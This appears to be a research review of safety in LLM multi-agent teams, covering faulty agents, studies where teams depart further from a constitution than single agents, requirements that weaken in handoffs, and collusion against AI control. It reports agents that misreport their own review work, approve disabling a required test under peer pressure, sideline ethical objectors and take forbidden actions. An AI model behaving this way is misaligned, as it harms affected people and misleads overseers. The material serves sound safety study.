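A team can also be designed to succeed despite a faulty member, even if nobody identifies that member. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing teams, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams (where all members talk to each other) and 23.7 per cent in chains (where each agent passes its work to the next).

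The hierarchical teams had an advantage besides their hierarchy. One of them, for example, had two debaters and a judge, who could compare the faulty debater's answer with the other debater's answer to the same question. In a chain with one programmer, the tester has no second version to compare with the faulty code.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a very different ranking when they disrupted messages instead of agents. They delayed, removed or corrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of disrupted runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for chains and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical teams.

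Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from runs in which a disruption hit the final hand-over, where one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In a flat team, the deciding agent could often get the same evidence another way. When the disruption affected an earlier request or observation, the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Changing to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

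Knowing that a team is "flat" or "hierarchical" is therefore not enough to predict how well it will cope. In both studies, teams coped better when the deciding agent had a second source for the answer or the evidence, but the agent also has to detect that it needs one. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7 per cent of failures gave no immediate warning, rising to 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing.

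Huang and colleagues tested adding an inspector that reviews and corrects messages, and telling every agent to challenge the messages it receives. Together, these remedies recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the performance lost in the more vulnerable teams. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents could recover missing evidence only if the disruption had left some route to it intact. Adding another copy of the same model may not help when the fault is in the model's reasoning, because both copies may make the same mistake.

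## Teams of aligned models that behave worse than one model

A team can do harm even when every member works properly and every message arrives. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that a group of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives corrigibility as an example of a property that a group can lack even when its members have it.

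In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Their main experiments used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a constitution, a published statement of how the model should act. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals than the single agents but departed further from the constitution.

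### A consultancy and a software team

In ten of the tasks, a consulting firm writes a proposal in response to a client's request, such as a bank's request for help making more profit from its loans. Each scenario is based on conduct for which a US federal agency took action against a company. The bank's request, for instance, resembles the business behind Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending.

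The consulting team has managers, specialists and interns, who email the agents on their contact lists, and a communications director, who writes the proposal. The single agent gets the same list of roles and must simulate a discussion among them before it writes, so that role-playing alone can't explain a difference between the team and the single agent.

Seven language models from different companies graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for ethics. The ethics rubric has eight parts based on Anthropic's constitution, including discrimination, privacy and personal security. A high ethics score therefore means that a proposal fits the constitution, and Shen and colleagues don't claim it means more than that.

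The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager splits the work among coding agents. The coders share a codebase, and another coder must approve each finished part. One task is to recommend 50 news articles that attract many views but contain little misinformation. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers scored each task by running the finished program on new data.

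### The sepsis task

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same authors, gives exact figures for its version of the sepsis task. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The agents have to write a program that catches at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keeps the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

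These targets are incompatible. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27. Even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The budget allows only 14 treatments, so a program that stays within it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents know both targets and have to decide by how much to miss each one.

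In Shen and colleagues' experiments, single agents and teams wrote different kinds of programs. With Opus 4.5, 45 of 50 single agents wrote a prompt that asks a language model about each patient without showing it any solved cases. These programs tended to select every patient for treatment. Teams included solved cases in the prompt in 38 of 50 runs. This made their programs more selective about whom to treat, but also made them miss more cases of sepsis. The pattern was weaker with Opus 4.1. On scales from 0 to 1, its teams scored 0.163 higher than single agents on cost and 0.154 lower on missed cases.

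The comparison shows that the same model resolves the conflict between the hospital's targets differently when several agents share the work. When the researchers explicitly permitted unethical behaviour, single agents still refused to discharge patients whose lives would be at risk, while teams were more willing to put the budget first. It is debatable whether the single agent made the right choice, because a program that treats everyone gets a perfect safety score at four times the budget, and a human engineer would probably tell the hospital that its targets conflict.

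### How large the gap was

The gap was much larger in the consulting tasks. Single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 7-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal gets close to full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals excluded.

In its request, the bank said that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who refinanced frequently and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team proposed finding customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. The team's plan scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

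The language-model graders might have been rewarding cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal, and they judged what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the language models. The gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much raters would agree with each other.

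### Constraints that never reach the subtask

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why teams behaved differently. One reason was that managers split the work into subtasks. A single agent sees the whole request, but agents on a team tended to drop any constraint that their subtask didn't mention. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only searched the web or made financial projections did their part without considering the ethics.

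One team's news program contradicted its own documentation. The agent that wrote the documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, though it set the limit at 20 per cent when the task said 5. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article a priority of

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest priority first. The code therefore *promoted* articles that it had identified as misinformation. They made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent's program, and brought in 4.1 million views instead of 2.7 million.

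This may have been an ordinary programming mistake, similar to those made by the coding pairs in *CooperBench*, rather than a decision to favour views. If it was a mistake, part of the gap in alignment is a gap in competence. Shen and colleagues accept that coordination failures can produce such a gap.

### Objections that don't spread

The other reason was that agents who noticed a problem rarely changed the final proposal. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe consulting agents that ignored emails raising ethical concerns and left the senders out of later conversations. If an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it. STEAM's repair routine could similarly work around a member that had stopped for a good reason.

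Other agents objected too mildly when a teammate suggested something unethical. They added warnings or compliance measures but kept the suggestion. In the software team, agents deferred to each other too much. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

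Pressure from teammates can also make a model behave worse. In a test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), one teammate asks a model to approve switching off a required software test. Under the same safety rule, the model approved in 8 per cent of cases with fifteen neutral teammates and in 43 per cent with fifteen who supported the request. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes checked only a few of the logs when reviewing sixteen teammates for misconduct, then reported on all sixteen.

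### Different structures and newer models

To see whether a better-designed team would avoid the problem, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, which had between 3 and 16 agents and differed in hierarchy, roles and who could email whom. These features had little effect on the ethics scores, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics did matter. Adding even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

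The choice of model mattered more. The table shows how far teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in two kinds of task. In the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap was unchanged.

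The GPT models did not show the same gap. GPT-4.1 agents scored low on the constitution rubric even when they worked alone, which left little room for a team to do worse. Because OpenAI doesn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them with a rubric based on OpenAI's specification, and found differences in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini teams often couldn't format their emails correctly, so they did worse than single agents on the business goals. An earlier abstract, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported greater misalignment "across all settings". The later title, which says only that teams *can be* less aligned, fits the evidence better.

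Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, using teams of one manager and eight coders. The table shows how many percentage points higher single agents scored than teams. The sepsis score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
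| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. So Opus 4.5's small gaps were not the start of a trend, and a good result in one task is weak evidence of a good result in another. The gap also depends on how the team works. Opus 4.1 teams fell 0.154 behind on sepsis in the first study but only 0.047 in this one, where the manager and coders followed a different procedure.

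Shen and colleagues studied only two applications, and they note that other team designs might behave better than a single agent. They also note that enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that their raters were not experts in ethics. The follow-up used only Claude models and shares authors with the original study, so it is not an independent replication.

### Making one agent responsible for the whole

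Shen and colleagues report that simple review, in which agents check each other's work, didn't close the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

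Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager made one coder the *safety lead*, with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and permission to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before splitting the work, and gave it to every coder. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team in percentage points, across all five models:

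| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document together did better than a single agent on sepsis and recovered about two thirds of the loss on news. The lead alone recovered almost none of the loss on news.

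The theory of joint intentions would suggest making every member responsible for the shared goal. Srinivasan and colleagues tried telling each coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this did not reliably help. They suspect *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. It is often sensible for a coding agent to stay within its assigned task, but if every agent does so, none of them checks the complete program.

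To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete sepsis program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. These behaviours were less common in teams. After the researchers adjusted for them, the single agent's advantage on sepsis shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9. This suggests that the behaviours contributed to the gap but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign them at random. On news, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so most of that gap has another explanation.

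The safety document seems to work differently. It didn't make agents test the program more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious when writing their own parts.

### Requirements that weaken in a handoff

Agents can also omit or weaken a written requirement when they delegate a task. *SemaClaw* (2026) explains that an orchestrator delegates to a subagent through a prompt, so the subagent gets the right task only if the orchestrator words the prompt correctly. No fixed format forces the orchestrator to include every constraint.

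Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one example, an agent has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline. A reviewer correctly notes that the required security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete later, so the requirement no longer stops the next agent from asking to send the summary.

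The study covers 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had identified such a requirement. When the handoff stated the requirement directly, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. Handoffs that left the next agent to sort out the missing approval weakened the requirement in 76.7 per cent of runs, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent. Summarising the requirement over several steps weakened it more often, in 97.2 per cent of runs, but led to forbidden actions in 31.9 per cent.

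Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. Without repair, the handoffs led to forbidden actions in 85.2 per cent of runs. Restoring four pieces of information reduced this to zero: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. In a similar test, restoring only the instruction to stop also reduced forbidden actions to zero, while restoring only the statement of what was missing left them at 73.4 per cent. Telling the agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well as a full repair, but it left the handoff damaged, so the handoff could still mislead a later agent.

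These rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose rewrites that were likely to weaken a requirement, and they told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The contrast between wordings carries over best to ordinary use, because the underlying permissions were the same for every wording.

Information also gets lost when subagents report back to the orchestrator. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent can't open a World Bank page because the site blocks robots. It doesn't report this, so the orchestrator keeps sending it requests that fail for the same reason. Similarly, an orchestrator can't respond to a safety problem if it never receives information about it.

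*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes having a program enforce constraints during delegation, so that they no longer depend on the wording of a prompt. Its main rules are:

- A delegated goal may narrow the permissions of the goal it came from, but never widen them.
- When several subtasks run together, the program checks the possible orders of their actions. If an agent adds another subtask, the program checks the whole combination again.
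- A new plan has to take account of what the agents have already done. It can't restore a budget they have spent or erase an obligation.

The second rule resembles Durfee's method for merging robots' plans, and the third would stop the three purchasing agents from getting back their 100 dollars by starting again. But the rules need constraints that a program can check before each action. A requirement such as a sepsis program catching 95 per cent of cases can be checked only by running the finished program, so it also needs a final test and an agent responsible for that test.

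### Side effects of joint plans

Planning researchers know a version of this problem in which no subtask is harmful by itself, and they call the unintended harm a *negative side effect*. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied single agents, and that having several agents would require identifying whose actions caused the harm.

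*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes a way to reduce side effects that agents cause together. For example, one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without trouble, but several doing so at once block the corridor for people. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the combined plan and divides it among the robots, and each robot plans again, taking its share into account.

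A robot's share depends on how much it could have reduced the penalty by itself, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method first calculates

*bᵢ* = ½ · (*R*ₘₐₓ + *R* − *Rᵢ*)

where *R* is the current penalty, *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible penalty, and *Rᵢ* is the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have achieved with the others unchanged. It then divides *R* in proportion to these values.

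Suppose the penalty is 10 if two or more large shelves are in the corridor and 0 otherwise. Robots A and B carry large shelves and robot C carries a small one. If either A or B had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been 0, so each has *b* = ½ · (10 + 10 − 0) = 10. C couldn't have changed the penalty, so its value is ½ · (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. The shares are 4 for A, 4 for B and, because of a quirk of the formula, 2 for C.

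In a test with two real robots, the method reduced the share of harmful states they encountered from 40 to 10 per cent. In simulations, replanning for only half of the robots usually reduced the penalty considerably. The method assumes that the robots don't affect one another's tasks and that the monitor already knows which combinations are harmful. It puts each robot's task first and avoids side effects only as far as the task allows. If a sepsis team treated its budget as the task, it would stay within budget first and then save as many patients as it could, so it would need the opposite order.

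*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested side-effect penalties on language-model agents. In its experiments, agents asked each other for favours, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. Penalising that harm reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Agents also granted 70.5 per cent of favours instead of 77.5, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

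The study also tested an automatic check that alerts agents when their changes break something downstream. One version also identifies the exact code responsible. The results suggest this feedback can help agents find a safer way to do the favour instead of refusing it.

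## The dispute over the literature's value for AI safety

Several proposed fixes for failing language-model teams resemble methods that planning researchers developed decades ago. Researchers still disagree about how useful this older literature is for AI safety. They dispute whether its results apply to language models at all, and whether cooperation between agents with the same goal is the right problem to work on.

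### Builders who start from scratch

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that most builders of language-model teams borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent systems research but ignore its methods. They warn that the field may lose momentum by revisiting problems that earlier researchers have dealt with.

One such problem is timing. If one agent sends data to another at irregular intervals, a new batch may arrive before the second agent has finished processing the previous one, which may cause errors. The standard remedies are to store the new batch until the agent is free, or to tell the sender to wait. Most language-model teams avoid the problem by having agents work in a fixed order, or in parallel without interacting. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting asynchronously (without a shared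 schedule). For scale, they cite a separate list of over 1,400 papers on language-model agents. They don't say that they checked all of these, so the true number could be higher.

La Malfa and colleagues also criticise the reliance on ordinary language. In the 1990s, researchers designed structured languages such as KQML, in which a label on each message shows what kind of act it is. The label would show whether "A car is coming" is information, a warning or an order to get out of the way. They further object that developers train each model by itself to answer users, so any cooperation comes from the orchestrator or the prompt. They want models to learn cooperation and competition during their basic training, which goes well beyond reusing old methods.

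Wooldridge, who co-wrote the paper, has since made a more hopeful case in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a keynote lecture for the AAMAS conference. He recalls that the field began with the metaphor of a team of experts solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. He cites DeepMind's co-Scientist, a research system with exactly the structure the field envisaged decades ago, and asks what lessons the older work holds for language-model agents. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Large Language Models* (IAS@NTU, 2026), a Singapore institute's report on an earlier version of the talk, adds that Wooldridge discussed which problems become more pressing when many agents act for users.

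The co-Scientist example suggests that the old design works, but not that ignoring the literature does harm. Either DeepMind drew on the older research, so at least one builder did not neglect it, or its engineers reached the same design without it.

La Malfa and colleagues set out the main reply to their own argument, which is that simple orchestrators and workflows designed by people may be enough for most practical purposes, and that better models may overcome the remaining problems with memory and invented facts. The older standards have also been tried already. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, recall that an earlier attempt to standardise agent communication, by a body called FIPA, failed. Its formal language required all agents to share a predefined vocabulary and worked badly in new situations.

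The neglect probably matters more for some methods than for others. Explicit commitments saved time in the Minecraft experiments but hardly raised success rates, whereas written and enforced rules improved the results of coding teams. La Malfa and colleagues are also mostly concerned with scientific progress, so their argument needs a further step before it has much bearing on safety. They come closest to the subject when they argue that a guardrail that must take effect whenever a certain event occurs can't depend on a language model, because many models give varying answers to the same prompt even on their most predictable setting. They suggest pairing language models with formal planners, as LaMMA-P and PIP-LLM do.

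### Concepts without theorems

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) keeps many of the old concepts but not the theorems that came with them. It describes a research system by eight components: its agents, the available operations, who can message whom and how, who may use which operation, the shared state, the rules for who acts next, the starting conditions and the evaluator.

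This kind of description can reveal a design choice that matters for safety. In Glia, a system that designs software for scheduling work on computer clusters, a supervisor agent reviews a researcher agent's work. The word "supervisor" doesn't specify what that agent may do. In Akhbari's notation, the supervisor's set of permitted operations is empty, so it can't edit the code or run the simulator. Glia's designers chose this to keep it an independent reviewer rather than a second worker.

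Akhbari gives up the theorems for three main reasons:

- Classical theories often represent an agent by explicit beliefs and intentions and reason about those. A language model consists of trained weights and a stretch of text, and nobody can read either as a reliable list of beliefs.
- A Dec-POMDP requires the probability of each result of each joint action. Nobody has such a model for everything an agent can do with a command line or a web search.
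- A Dec-POMDP also fixes the agents and their possible actions at the start, but a language-model team may create new agents or change their permissions during a run.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that most formal descriptions of interacting programs assume each program always responds in the same way. Such a description can hold only on average for language models. The meaning of messages can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

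Agents may be able to coordinate by conversation instead of formal protocols, but there is reason not to rely on this. Bădică and colleagues give the example of an agent that announces, "I will now summarize the meeting notes." A second agent can infer that it should leave the notes alone, even if no designer foresaw the situation. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a shift from exchanging low-level data to reasoning about meaning. But Bădică and colleagues concede that coordination by conversation has no formal guarantees, and that experiments have not yet shown that agents told to cooperate will always do so. The coding pairs wrote incompatible code even though they messaged each other freely.

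The same trade-off applies to rules of conduct. A classical designer might require any agent that enters a park to pay a fee, and have a monitor fine those that don't. With a precise set of such rules, the designer could sometimes prove that gridlock would never occur if every agent obeyed. Developers of language-model agents instead write instructions such as "always respect user privacy" and train the model to follow them. This instruction covers far more situations than the fee rule, but nobody can establish exactly what the model treats as private.

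The best reply to Akhbari is that many guarantees don't require a model of the agent's mind. The actor model, which dates from 1973, treats each agent as a sealed unit that reacts to messages, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* applies this idea to language models. Ye and Tan similarly draw on older research on norms for their contracts, in which a resource limit is a prohibition and a quality threshold is an obligation. Enforcing the limit doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its budget.

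This reply applies only to what a program can observe and control. A program can count web searches or block changes to a particular file, but it can't reliably identify a discriminatory loan proposal. Akhbari's point about unmodelled effects still applies, since a command that the program permits may change things the program doesn't model. The reply's practical value therefore depends on how many serious harms can be expressed as conditions that a program can check in advance.

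### A capability that companies will pay for anyway

A more fundamental objection is that better coordination may not make the world safer even if the methods work. In a 2020 post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help with *existential safety*, which means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction or worse. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. Five of the areas show the pattern (all scores are out of 10):

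| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Critch expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He thought the most helpful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But even these projects might help machines cooperate "at the exclusion of humans", who could gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster.

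Critch gave the low score despite expecting most of the existential risk from AI to come from the complexity of multi-agent behaviour. Critch rated the field's educational value at 6 because it lets researchers see how hard such systems are to control.

The scores are for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is related to cooperative planning but includes competitive training and excludes planners that work from hand-written descriptions of actions. The commercial argument applies to both fields, since Amazon has obvious reasons to pay for better robot traffic. The worry about excluding people applies more directly to teams of language-model agents that divide up a company's work than to a warehouse planner whose targets people set. Critch returned to the wider subject in a 2023 paper with Stuart Russell. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes that paper as framing catastrophic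 risks in terms of delegation to AI systems and the responsibilities of those who delegate. That summary includes no new score for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so the 2 out of 10 is best read as Critch's opinion in 2020.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) hypothesize in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits participants, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. If everyone acquires skills that also help with threats or deception, the gains in those areas should partly cancel out, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They also point out that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, have tended to outdo smaller parasitic ones.

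This doesn't fully answer Critch, because the hypothesis is about widely shared gains, and gains are not widely shared in the relevant sense if machines become much better at cooperating with one another than with people. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the general danger, citing criminals who cooperate through anonymous markets and bidders who rig an auction.

A stronger reply is that companies will fund some parts of coordination but may neglect others. A company loses money when its robots block one another, so it will pay to fix that. It has less reason to fix a team that serves the client well by harming someone else, as the consulting teams did. Critch makes the related point that harmful side effects are easier to punish by law when one party is clearly responsible, so companies may give less attention to harm that several parties cause together. By this standard, research on keeping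 constraints in force when a team splits up the work deserves a higher score than research on faster path finding.

Another of Critch's arguments is a reason to value proofs. To be even 55 per cent sure that a million AI operations will all avoid some disaster, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each on average. Ordinary testing can hardly provide that much confidence. A proof that a planner never sends two robots into the same cell covers any number of moves, if the robots move as the model assumes.

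Even so, some methods are hard to classify as either capability or safety work. For example, STEAM's repair routine can also work around a deliberate shutdown.

### Agents with different interests

Dafoe and colleagues have their own reservation about the literature on shared goals. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if the other drivers could guarantee not to take the space, but they can't make a binding promise. A cooperative planner would assign the space to one of the cars. That works if all the cars serve the same goal, but if they have separate owners who each want the space, the owners need trust, enforceable promises or an institution that settles disputes.

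Players' interests usually overlap in part and conflict in part. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players' interests overlap at least partly. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a person and an AI system have purely common interests when alignment succeeds, and they call this an "edge case" among cooperation problems. They conclude that research on mixed interests needs to complement research on common ones. In 2020, they thought that machine-learning researchers paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, and recommended more work on both common and mixed interests.

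The division of failures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* shows how much of the danger cooperative planning covers:

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want the agents to cooperate? | What cooperative planning offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly so | Yes | Its main subject: dividing work, settling conflicts between plans and agreeing on conventions |
| Conflict | Different | Yes | Help with carrying out an agreement, but no reason for agents to make or keep one |
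| Collusion | Usually competing, sometimes shared | No | No direct remedy, and better coordination may make it easier |

Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination (the first row) to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The same improvements may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

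Collusion is a particular concern for AI safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check or challenge another, and so depend on the two not working together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also uses "collusion" for agents that share a goal people wouldn't want them to pursue. Better task allocation and firmer commitments would make such a team more dangerous, which supports Critch's worry.

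The best reply is that teams with a single owner are already common and can do serious harm. Hammond and colleagues themselves think that shared goals will most likely arise in practice when one person or organisation deploys several agents. By contrast, when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced their work in *New Report* in February 2025, it said that most of the dynamics described had not yet emerged. Miscoordination may also not fade as expected. In some tests, newer coding agents lose less by working in pairs, but the safety gap between Claude teams and single agents has not shrunk steadily from one model to the next.

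Agents with different owners can also fail because they coordinate poorly. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created the clash deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen on real roads. But neither driver gains by blocking an ambulance, so the remedy is a shared convention rather than a better incentive. Similarly, two companies may both prefer any of several deals to none and still end up in conflict because their agents insist on different ones.

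### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

The disagreement between La Malfa et al. and Akhbari is fairly small and mainly factual. Both find the old concepts useful and accept that a language model's behaviour comes with no guarantee. They disagree about whether placing older methods around the model would make teams reliable enough to justify the effort. Controlled experiments could settle this for one method at a time.

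Critch and Dafoe et al. mostly address where researchers should direct their efforts, which evidence alone can't decide. Someone who cares chiefly about human extinction could accept every result about warehouse robots and still rate the research low, while a hospital that runs delivery robots would reasonably rate it higher. Critch's claim that companies will fund this work is compatible with the claim that builders neglect the literature, because a company can spend heavily on agent teams without reading older papers about them.

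Each position also includes predictions that evidence could support or weaken:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting older methods is costly | Teams that use such a method keep to their limits more reliably than otherwise identical teams with the same budget | Plain conversation does equally well in repeated comparisons |
| The old guarantees don't carry over | Harm keeps getting past correctly built limits through effects that nobody modelled | Enforced limits hold in long use, even when agents try to get around them |
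| Coordination research mainly adds capability | Better-coordinated teams finish more work but break as many constraints and ignore as many stop orders | The same methods reduce violations, and companies had not been developing them on their own |
| Different interests are the greater danger | Failures within single-owner teams become rare as models improve, while conflict and collusion increase | The most serious incidents keep coming from single-owner teams |

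The last comparison will be the hardest to make fairly. A conflict between two companies' agents gives at least one of the companies a reason to complain in public, but interference among one company's own agents may be known only to people who would prefer not to report it.
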